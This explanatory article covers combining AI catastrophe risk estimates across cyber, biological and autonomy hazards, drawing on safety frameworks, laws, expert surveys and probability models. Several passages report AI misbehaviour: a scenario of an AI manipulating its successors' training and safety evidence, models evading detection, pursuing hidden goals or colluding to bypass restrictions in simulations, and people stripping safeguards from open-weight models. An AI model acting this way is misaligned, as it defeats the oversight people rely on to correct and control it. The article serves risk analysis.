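# Adding up AI catastrophe risk when cyber, biological and autonomy hazards share causes

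## Why AI catastrophe risks are estimated separately and what is lost

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence contributes to very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. Developers, regulators and researchers mostly study this risk one hazard at a time. One group of specialists tests whether an AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated agent) could help someone make a biological weapon. Another tests whether it can break into computer networks, and others look for signs that it might act against its developer's instructions. Even if each group does its work well, they can still leave open how likely it is that at least one of these things happens, which is probably what a government would want to know first.

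Adding or multiplying the separate estimates will not give the overall risk, because the hazards have causes in common. A model that plans well and operates software on its own is more useful to both a hacker and a weapon maker, and also harder to supervise. If thieves copy the model, they get all of its abilities. A cause like this, which raises the risk from several hazards at once, is a *shared driver*.

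### The three hazard domains

A *hazard domain* is a class of catastrophe that specialists assess separately. Most testing covers three domains, which are cyber, biological and autonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives nearly the same list as the basis for the tests that leading AI companies typically run, but it lists "sudden loss of control" instead of autonomy and broadens biology to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Within CBRN, biology tends to come first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's plan for complying with AI safety laws, prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do the most damage.

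In a cyber catastrophe, a criminal gang could use a model to find unknown flaws in a power grid's control software and shut off electricity to a large region for weeks in winter, and people would die in hospitals and unheated homes. In a biological catastrophe, a few people with basic scientific training could use a model to coach them through steps that used to need a specialist, then release a pathogen that starts a pandemic.

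The autonomy domain covers serious harm from an AI system that acts without, or against, human direction. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI developer Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, describes how such a case could begin. An AI system used heavily inside a major AI company manipulates how the company trains the system's successors and the evidence staff use to judge their safety. In a hypothetical continuation, the successors run payment systems and power stations, and nobody can stop them.

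The domains overlap. If an AI agent attacks the power grid on its own initiative, the result is both a cyber and an autonomy catastrophe, and anyone adding up risks across domains has to assign it to one domain or count it twice.

There are still good practical reasons to estimate these risks separately. Someone who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work usually cannot judge whether its attack code would. The protections also differ. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a *domain safeguard*, a protection against one hazard, and does not protect the power grid from cyberattacks.

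### How companies and lawmakers divide the risk

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, setting out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Most frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards in a domain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its newer governance framework, written with Californian and European law in mind, has four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three and describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage. It then sorts models into tiers within each category. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices meaningful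 help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It can reach the second cyber tier by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For loss of control, the second tier involves expert-level work on long tasks and a reliable ability to evade detection. These descriptions of ability are sensible, but they have no common unit, so a second tier in one category can't be added to a second tier in another. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, its reviewers go through the tiers for each category and apply safety margins, but the company describes no step in that procedure for combining the tiers.

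Developers then also make decisions one domain at a time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence included a marked advance in agentic coding, the ability to complete long programming jobs with little help. That skill is useful for hacking, but it would also be useful to an AI system trying to escape supervision.

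Anthropic's policy sets separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI systems (those whose goals differ from what their developers intended) in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in promising regular Risk Reports that assess "the overall level of risk". It has also described these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, but a company could do that thoroughly without adding up risk across hazards. Anthropic also identifies a shared driver of these hazards, warning that automated AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

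These two companies are probably among the more careful ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Without a stated maximum, a company has nothing to compare a combined risk estimate with, and so less reason to compute one.

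The main text in Europe is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting put the number at about 5 to 15 companies in a statement that accompanies the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

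Signatories must always assess four "systemic" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one they build scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical". They must then show that each risk is acceptable and that "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable too. This last requirement covers a model that passes all four separate checks but is still too dangerous overall. But the European Commission gives no method for combining the four estimates and doesn't require a total probability. Companies that rate risks in words can't add those ratings together.

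The Code does contain much of the material needed to assess these risks together. Its list of possible sources of risk includes long-range planning, tool use and vulnerability to theft of the model, none of which belongs to a single domain. Under the Code, companies identifying risks should also consider whether one risk could set off others.

California took a narrower route with Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from "a single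 incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers do not have to total the risk across the three hazards. The single-incident rule also makes it easy to miss harms that coincide. Suppose that in one week an unsupervised AI agent attacks hospital computers, killing 30 people, and a chemical release planned with a model's help kills 30 more in another city. Neither reaches the threshold unless the authorities treat them as one incident, even though the emergency services would face both at once.

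The gap is partly methodological. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that European and Californian lawmakers want risk assessments but have left the methods largely undefined, and that researchers have not agreed on the best methods. Even within a single domain, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent of one another, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

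### From capability to risk

Thresholds describe a model's capabilities, which are sources of risk. Safety engineers define risk itself by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard in using this definition. Jackson and colleagues insist on distinguishing capability from risk because a better test score does not translate directly into more harm, which also depends on people, targets and defences.

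In the power grid example, the capability is the model's ability to find the flaw. A blackout also requires an actor who wants to attack the grid and has access to the model, either through an account whose safeguards they can get around or through a stolen copy. The target must be a grid operator that runs the flawed software. The defence must also fail, which means that nobody fixes the flaw in time, nobody notices the intruders, and the backup controls do not work. If the operator installs the fix a week earlier, there is no blackout, even though the model and its test scores are the same.

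Risk can also rise sharply while a model's abilities stay the same, for instance because a copy leaks. In the autonomy domain, the AI system itself is the actor, so the assessor has to examine its tendencies rather than a criminal's motives.

Breaking the risk up like this shows where the domains overlap. Defences at the end of the chain are mostly separate. For example, a grid operator's backup controls don't protect anyone from a pathogen. Capability and access, at the start of the chain, are much less separate. Hackers and weapon makers can both use one leaked copy of a model, and skills such as planning help with almost any task. Researchers can measure how closely dangerous abilities rise together across benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. A protection at the start of the chain, such as securing the stored model against theft or delaying its release, is an *upstream safeguard*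 because it acts on a shared driver and so affects several domains.

### Probability with two coins

A probability is a number between 0 (the event cannot happen) and 1 (it is certain). An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so its probability expresses how strongly someone expects it, given the evidence. The estimate must also specify a time period, because a 1% chance this year is very different from a 1% chance this century.

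Let one coin stand for the cyber domain and another for the biological domain. Each throw is one year, and tails means a catastrophe. With fair coins, the chance of tails is 1/2 for each, whatever the other coin does. That is the *domain estimate*, which statisticians call the marginal probability. The *joint risk* is the probability that two or more domains produce catastrophes in the period, here that both coins land tails. The *total risk* is the probability that at least one does. For two domains the three quantities are tied together:

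total risk = first domain estimate + second domain estimate − joint risk

The subtraction is there because the sum counts the years with two catastrophes twice.

Separate domain estimates leave out *dependence*, the degree to which a catastrophe in one domain changes the probability of one in another. Suppose a coin is tossed each year for each of two domains, and tails means a catastrophe. If the coins are tossed separately, there is no dependence, and the joint risk (the probability of both catastrophes in the same year) is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If a hidden mechanism always makes the coins match, each still lands tails half the time, but the joint risk is 1/2. If the mechanism always makes them differ, the joint risk is 0 and exactly one catastrophe happens every year.

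*Expected harm* is a different quantity, the average loss with each outcome weighted by its probability. If one catastrophe costs $1 billion and two in the same year cost $2 billion, expected harm is $1 billion a year regardless of how the coins are linked. But a second crisis may well cost more if the first has already filled the hospitals and occupied the engineers. The last column of the table therefore uses an assumed cost of $5 billion for two together.

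| How the coins fall | Joint risk | Total risk | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/4 | 3/4 | $1.75 billion |
| Always matching | 1/2 | 1/2 | $2.5 billion |
| Always different | 0 | 1 | $1 billion |

When catastrophes are rare, adding the separate estimates often gives a close approximation of the total risk, which is the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose two domains each have a 1% risk. The sum is 2%, and the total risk is 1.99% if the domains are independent. If the two catastrophes always happen together, the total risk is 1%, so with two domains the sum is too high by a factor of two at most. Dependence has a much larger effect on the joint risk, which is the chance of both catastrophes. With the same domain estimates, the joint risk is 1 in 10,000 if the domains are independent and 1 in 100 if the catastrophes always happen together, a hundredfold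 difference.

Three practical questions depend on which row of the table is closest to the truth. One is how shared causes change the total risk. If the domain estimates are held fixed, a cause that makes catastrophes fall in the same years lowers the total, from 3/4 to 1/2 in the fair-coin example. But a real shared cause, such as a leaked model, would usually also raise the domain estimates, which raises the total.

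Separate estimates also don't show how much a safeguard for one domain is worth. A perfect cyber safeguard would remove the cyber coin. If the coins were independent, the total risk would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. If they always matched, it would stay at 1/2, because the biological coin would still land tails in every year the cyber coin would have. Expected harm, however, would drop to $0.5 billion in both cases, which is a bigger saving for the matching coins.

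The last is how much *response capacity* a country needs when crises coincide. Response capacity is the people, equipment and decision time available to contain crises in a given period. A team that can handle one catastrophe a year faces two in a quarter of years if the coins are independent, and in half of years if they match. A planner who has only the two domain estimates cannot tell which case to staff for.

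## Defining the catastrophes and collecting an estimate for each domain

Domain estimates can go into one formula only if they share a definition of catastrophe and a time period, and they rarely do. One group of forecasters estimates the chance of 100,000 deaths in a single year, while another estimates the chance of $100 billion in losses over five years. Anyone who wants a total therefore has to write down what counts as a catastrophe and put each possible event in exactly one domain before collecting probabilities.

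### What to fix before asking for a number

The definition has to settle how much harm counts, over what period, from which AI systems, and with which safeguards in place.

Harm thresholds range from just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in California's law to 800 million deaths in some forecasting tournaments. A threshold in money also needs a rule about which losses to add together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). If a cyber catastrophe means $100 billion of damage in a year, summed over all incidents, then one almost certainly happens every year with or without AI, and the cyber estimate will be close to 100%. Counting only single incidents, as California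 does, avoids this problem, and so does counting only the damage that AI adds.

Mismatched periods are easier to fix. Suppose one team reports a 6% risk over five years and another reports 2% a year. If the annual risk stays constant, it comes to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, over five years, so the second risk is larger even though the reported figure is a third of the first. A sign of this problem is that the ranking of domains changes when someone converts all the estimates to the same period. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful while AI keeps improving, so it is better to ask every team about the same years from the start.

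A risk estimate could cover one model, one company's models, or every AI system in the world, including stolen copies. A developer's estimate for its own model can be small while the worldwide risk is large. The risk also depends on how people get access to a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor that is 1 for a model on public sale and lower for one that only vetted customers can use. The factor can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its protections.

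A risk estimate can depend heavily on the safeguards it assumes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus in a laboratory. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Someone who uses either figure without its safeguard assumption could be wrong by a factor of about three.

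### Assigning each event to one domain

The next step is to choose a rule for classifying events that fit more than one domain. Under one workable rule, an event goes under autonomy if an AI system acted without, or against, human direction, whatever weapon the system used. If people were in charge, the event goes under the domain of whatever did the killing or the destruction, so hackers who break into a laboratory's controls and release a pathogen have caused a biological catastrophe. Other rules would work just as well, provided that every team uses the same one.

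When two teams include the same event, the total risk comes out too high. Double counting probably distorts the joint risk even more, because one catastrophe is counted as two in the same year, and a government could end up staffing for two crises when there is only one. Definitions overlap if a single news report would satisfy both. A quick test is to write a few hypothetical reports in advance and ask each team whether it has counted the events they describe. The answers show which events are in the sum twice and which are missing.

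The rule applies to events, not years. If a gang blacks out a region in March and an unrelated group starts a pandemic in October, those are two events in two domains, and that year counts toward the joint risk.

### The 2026 Delphi study

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, shows how hard it is to keep risk categories apart. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. The study surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more, assuming that companies and governments add no new protections.

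For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

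The average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks". With "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues explain in a note that the categories overlap, so the probabilities for the two should not simply be added. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a tool to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an AI system with goals of its own or an accident. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the event plausibly belongs in both categories.

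The categories also fit badly with the three domains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines computer attacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and its 21.0% is not broken down to show the share from cyber. Another category, "competitive dynamics", got 16.6% and covers races between developers that lead them to release unsafe systems. This is more a cause of catastrophe than a kind of catastrophe, and the harm would presumably come from a cyberattack, a pandemic or something else on the list.

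Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely at least one of the catastrophes was. They warn readers not to infer a high probability of this from the 18 figures, because catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated". The study collected something like domain estimates, but neither a total risk nor a joint risk. The warning is fair, since the 18 figures add up to at least 180% and a probability can't exceed 100%. The total risk still can't be lower than the largest of the figures.

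### Why forecasting tournaments give lower numbers

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded events and defend them against other forecasters. Many participants are superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with two such exercises, in which forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The top of that range is about a sixtieth of the highest figures from the Delphi study above.

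Part of the gap comes from definitions. The tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study set it at 1 million. The Delphi experts could also count financial losses and political harms in which nobody dies. The Delphi results are closer to those on forecasting platforms, differing by no more than about a factor of ten. Saeri and colleagues cite the example of a forecasting question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

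Estimates also depend on who gives them. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8%, and the median biological risk expert put it at 3%. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than experts in general.

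The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while forecasting studies often report medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated existential risk from AI, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

If effects of that size carried over to the Delphi study, the choice of panel and the choice of average would together account for roughly a factor of twelve. With a gap of sixty or more, differences in definitions would still have to explain a factor of roughly five or more. This calculation is crude because it uses ratios from other surveys and ignores three years of AI progress between the 2022 tournament and the Delphi study. But it suggests that we shouldn't treat the difference between a Delphi figure for one domain and a tournament figure for another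 as a difference between the hazards themselves.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

Analysts can ask about the steps that lead to harm instead of asking for one overall probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does this with a six-step method.

1. Choose the scenarios. In the cyber domain, combining types of attacker, target and attack method gives 560 possibilities. The team keeps a small set that is plausible, represents the wider domain and is likely to change with AI.
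2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing every stage of the attack, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents. To test the expert review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. Pick indicators of AI ability. These are usually benchmarks whose tasks someone can rank by difficulty.
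5. Ask experts how the quantities change as AI improves. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if its AI could reliably solve one benchmark task, and everything easier, but mostly failed at harder ones. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, giving a best guess and a plausible range.
6. Combine the answers. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

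The core of the calculation is multiplication. Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm triples to $60 million. (The method treats some of these quantities as independent, although better odds would probably attract more gangs.)

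Double counting can also happen within a scenario, where it makes the risk look too small. If the estimated chance of stealing data already allows for the risk of detection, adding a separate stage for avoiding detection counts that risk twice. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out any stage whose failure an earlier stage already covers.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It compared a world without useful AI with two others. In one, attackers had full use of the best AI of the time, with no working safeguards. In the other, their AI could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The best existing AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and the stronger AI raised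 the totals further.

These results depend heavily on who did the estimating. Nine human experts worked through a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the team used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where the two groups can be compared, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts may also partly explain why AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios, because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. So the cyber figures could well be too low, although nobody knows whether the human experts were closer to the truth.

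In the cyber report, "state of the art" means October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks. OpenAI's Astra, with its possibly "critical" cyber capability, came later. Anyone who copies the state-of-the-art result into a risk estimate for 2027 is using an estimate for old models as a forecast. A sign of this mistake is a number that has no date and stays the same when a much stronger model comes out. Murray and colleagues say that their results are illustrations, not predictions, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

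The method produces a *conditional* estimate, which is the risk if AI reaches a certain level. Turning it into a forecast also requires an estimate of how likely AI is to reach that level. For example, if a catastrophe has a 1% chance with weaker AI and a 3% chance with stronger AI, and there is a 50% chance that the stronger AI will be in use during the period, the domain estimate is 2%.

Even then, the cyber results are expected yearly losses, not the probabilities of catastrophe that a total needs. Thousands of small ransomware attacks can produce the same expected loss as a tiny chance of one enormous blackout. In principle the method can give the probability that losses exceed some figure, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates risk where rare events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those events separately. Catastrophes are such events,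 so the most detailed cyber work available still does not provide an estimate for the cyber domain.

### Biological estimates

More probability estimates exist for biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of an epidemic in 2028 under various assumptions about AI. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a narrower event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before and after a laboratory trial for the newest of the three studies, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

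| Source | Event | Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | None | 0.3% |
| | | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | No added help from AI | 0.15% |
| | | AI helps plan attacks and lets 10% more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza | 1.0% |
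| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | None, after the trial | 0.2% |
| | | A later trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| | | A later trial in which 50% of novices succeed | 1.3% |

("10% more" here means ten percentage points.)

None of these events matches the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe. The 100,000-death threshold is a tenth of the Delphi one, which on its own should make the biological probabilities higher. "Human-caused" also includes accidental leaks from laboratories that never used AI. The difference between two rows is a better estimate of the risk that AI adds. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, that difference is 1.2 percentage points a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates its own increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths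 a year, which implies that the average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people.

Some of the conditions have become outdated faster than others. Most of the Institute's participants did not expect AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the forecast is taken literally, the 1.5% figure has applied since then instead of the 0.3% figure.

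Yet the later forecasters, surveyed after o3 passed the test, also started at 0.3%. They were different people, and they may have expected better safeguards. Experts may also overestimate how much a test result will change their minds when they only imagine it. Either way, a conditional estimate is not necessarily the right forecast once AI meets the condition.

The trial's results are a reason for caution about benchmarks. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks. Of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards, 5.2% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, while virologists,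 whose median predictions were 30% and 40%, were furthest off.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. That is some reason to prefer superforecasters' lower numbers, but the laboratory evidence comes from one trial with fairly small groups, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical safety threshold for biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin. The 0.2% estimate for 2028 is probably best treated as well-organised opinion.

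### Estimates for autonomy

Autonomy has almost no history to base an estimate on, and no obvious baseline without AI. The Delphi study comes closest to a domain estimate with a stated threshold and period. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17% by 2030, or 9% with pragmatic safeguards. Some of those events presumably also fall under dangerous capabilities.

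*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews evidence on the properties an AI system would need to escape human control. It calls the overall risk "weakly plausible" but gives no probability, because these properties may all be necessary without being sufficient together, and no validated model describes how they combine. The same objection applies to the Delphi figure, since the experts had no such model either.

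Tests on AI systems can help a little. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gave 13 models a risk score and compared it with how often each model failed in contained simulations, which covered behaviour such as pursuing hidden goals and working with other AI systems to get around restrictions. A score like this might show which of two models is more likely to misbehave, but not how often misbehaviour would kill a million people, because that also depends on what the system controls and how quickly people notice.

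In a broader survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated existential risk from AI, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. In the same study, language models gave an average of about 10% and overwhelmingly named loss of control as the main cause. The models agree with each other far more than the researchers do, but this is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text. Both results also cover existential risk from AI of every kind, which is a different event from an autonomy catastrophe.

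Leaving autonomy out of the sum has the same effect as setting its risk to zero, and nothing in this evidence supports zero. It is more honest to include a wide range, labelled as expert opinion, and carry both its low and high ends through the calculation, even though one could reasonably conclude that no autonomy estimate is good enough to use.

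## Mapping the causes that the domains share

Domain estimates leave out dependence, so an analyst also has to work out which causes the catastrophes share. A good way to do this is to draw a map with a box for each cause and each catastrophe, and an arrow wherever one changes the probability of another.

### Drawing the map

The easiest way to map shared causes is to start with the catastrophes and work backwards, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls backward chaining. The analyst takes a harm, asks what had to be true just before it, and repeats the question until the answer is a feature of an AI system. For the regional blackout, the chain might run from the failed backup controls back to the model that found the software flaw.

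The analyst lists the conditions that could contribute to a catastrophe in each domain, using a separate sheet for each domain, and then compares the sheets. A condition that appears on more than one, such as "a capable model is available without safeguards", may be a shared cause. It should have a single box on the final map, with an arrow to each domain it affects. Separate boxes for each domain would make the domains look independent when they aren't.

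Wisakanto and colleagues also use a technique they call bottleneck analysis, which works forwards from an AI system's features to the harms they could cause. They hold every feature of an AI system constant except one, raise that one to its highest plausible level, and ask which harms become possible. If better planning alone makes harms possible in all three domains, planning belongs on the map as a shared cause.

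*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that each arrow needs its own evidence. A high score on a hacking benchmark supports an arrow from the model to break-ins, but not the next arrow, from break-ins to a weeks-long blackout.

### Where dependence enters

The most obvious connection between the domains is shared skills, including planning, using software tools and working on a task for days. Error correction may matter just as much. Complicated projects usually go wrong somewhere, and a model that can work out why an attempt failed is useful for both break-ins and laboratory procedures. One anonymous expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues expected tool-using agents and openly available models to spread too fast for testing and governance to keep up, and thought this would raise the risk of extreme harm through help for novice hackers and weapon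 makers and through more autonomous systems. That is one person's view, but benchmarks can show how closely the underlying skills rise together.

AI can also make defence harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and warns that AI may raise all three at once, by helping attackers, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If the three factors rise together, multiplying their averages understates the average risk, even within one domain. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and all three factors equal 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Each factor averages 2, so multiplying the averages gives 8, but the true average risk is (1 + 27) / 2, or 14.

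Access to a model determines who can use its skills. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) once a developer publishes them. Users can then get past the built-in safeguards with further training or cleverly worded prompts.

People often make such changes. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that someone had deliberately modified to lack safeguards. Most are presumably too weak to contribute to a catastrophe, but a strong one would be as useful to attackers as a stolen copy. A single trick that defeats several safeguards could have the same effect.

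A group that wants mass casualties and has a capable model raises both the cyber and the biological risk, so it is a shared cause. But a small group probably has the people and money for only one plot at a time, so if it causes a catastrophe in one domain, it is less likely to cause one in the other.

Groups that can switch methods also move risk between domains. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. If a biological filter improved, a group with those preferences might turn to hacking or, more likely, to guns and explosives.

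Some causes act on many groups at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more non-great-power conflict would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, particularly biological terrorism. Tests of AI models would not detect this cause.

Catastrophes can also share targets. Hospitals with outdated software are vulnerable both to criminals and to AI agents acting on their own, and the country would need those same hospitals in a pandemic. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures may become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on the same models and infrastructure. Finally, catastrophes can share responders, and two crises at once can overload agencies that would have contained either one alone.

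### One release, several attack routes

How to release a model is probably the clearest example of a shared cause that somebody chooses. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Harvard study from October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

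Stephen Casper, the computer scientist who counted the modified models, co-wrote the study. He told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the study takes its threshold for a major attack from existing AI laws, and that threshold matches California's. He expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed model (people can use closed models only through a company's service).

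This prediction is about access and applies to all three kinds of attack, so the release decision belongs above the cyber and biological boxes on the map, with an arrow to each. When a developer publishes a strong model's weights, that one decision changes the risk in both domains on the same day.

The prediction is fairly hard to disprove. It rules out little except an attack that uses a well-protected closed model, and after a successful attack few people would describe the model's protections as good. It is also about where an attack would come from, not how likely a second attack in another domain would be.

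The arrow from open weights to autonomy may be weaker than the arrows to cyber and biological hazards. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open models add more to the risk of human misuse than to the risk of an AI takeover. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so closed models aren't reliably controlled either. If the big companies solved alignment, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn others and prepare before open models caught up. This seems right as long as the lead lasts and the companies use it well. A map that gave open weights equally strong arrows to all three domains would overstate the dependence between autonomy and the other two.

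### A network with one shared cause

A *Bayesian network* makes it possible to calculate probabilities from the map. Each box becomes a node with a list of possible states, such as "yes" and "no". Each node has a table that gives the probability of each state, given the states of the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

The simplest useful version has one shared node and three domain nodes. Let the shared node be the leak of a highly capable model during the year, with arrows to the cyber, biological and autonomy nodes and no arrows between those three. The three domains are then *independent given the driver*. Once someone knows whether the leak happened, news of a catastrophe in one domain tells them nothing more about the others. The probability that all three catastrophes happen is:

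P(leak) × P(cyber | leak) × P(biological | leak) × P(autonomy | leak)
\+ P(no leak) × P(cyber | no leak) × P(biological | no leak) × P(autonomy | no leak)

The vertical bar means "given". Four yes-or-no nodes have 16 possible combinations, so describing them without any assumptions takes 15 probabilities. This network needs only seven: one for the leak and two for each domain. Having so many fewer to estimate helps a lot when every number has to come from expert judgement.

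To illustrate the shared node's effect with invented numbers, suppose a leak happens in one year out of ten. In a leak year, a cyber catastrophe and a biological catastrophe each have a 10% chance, and in other years each has a 1% chance. The overall estimate for each domain is then 1.9% a year.

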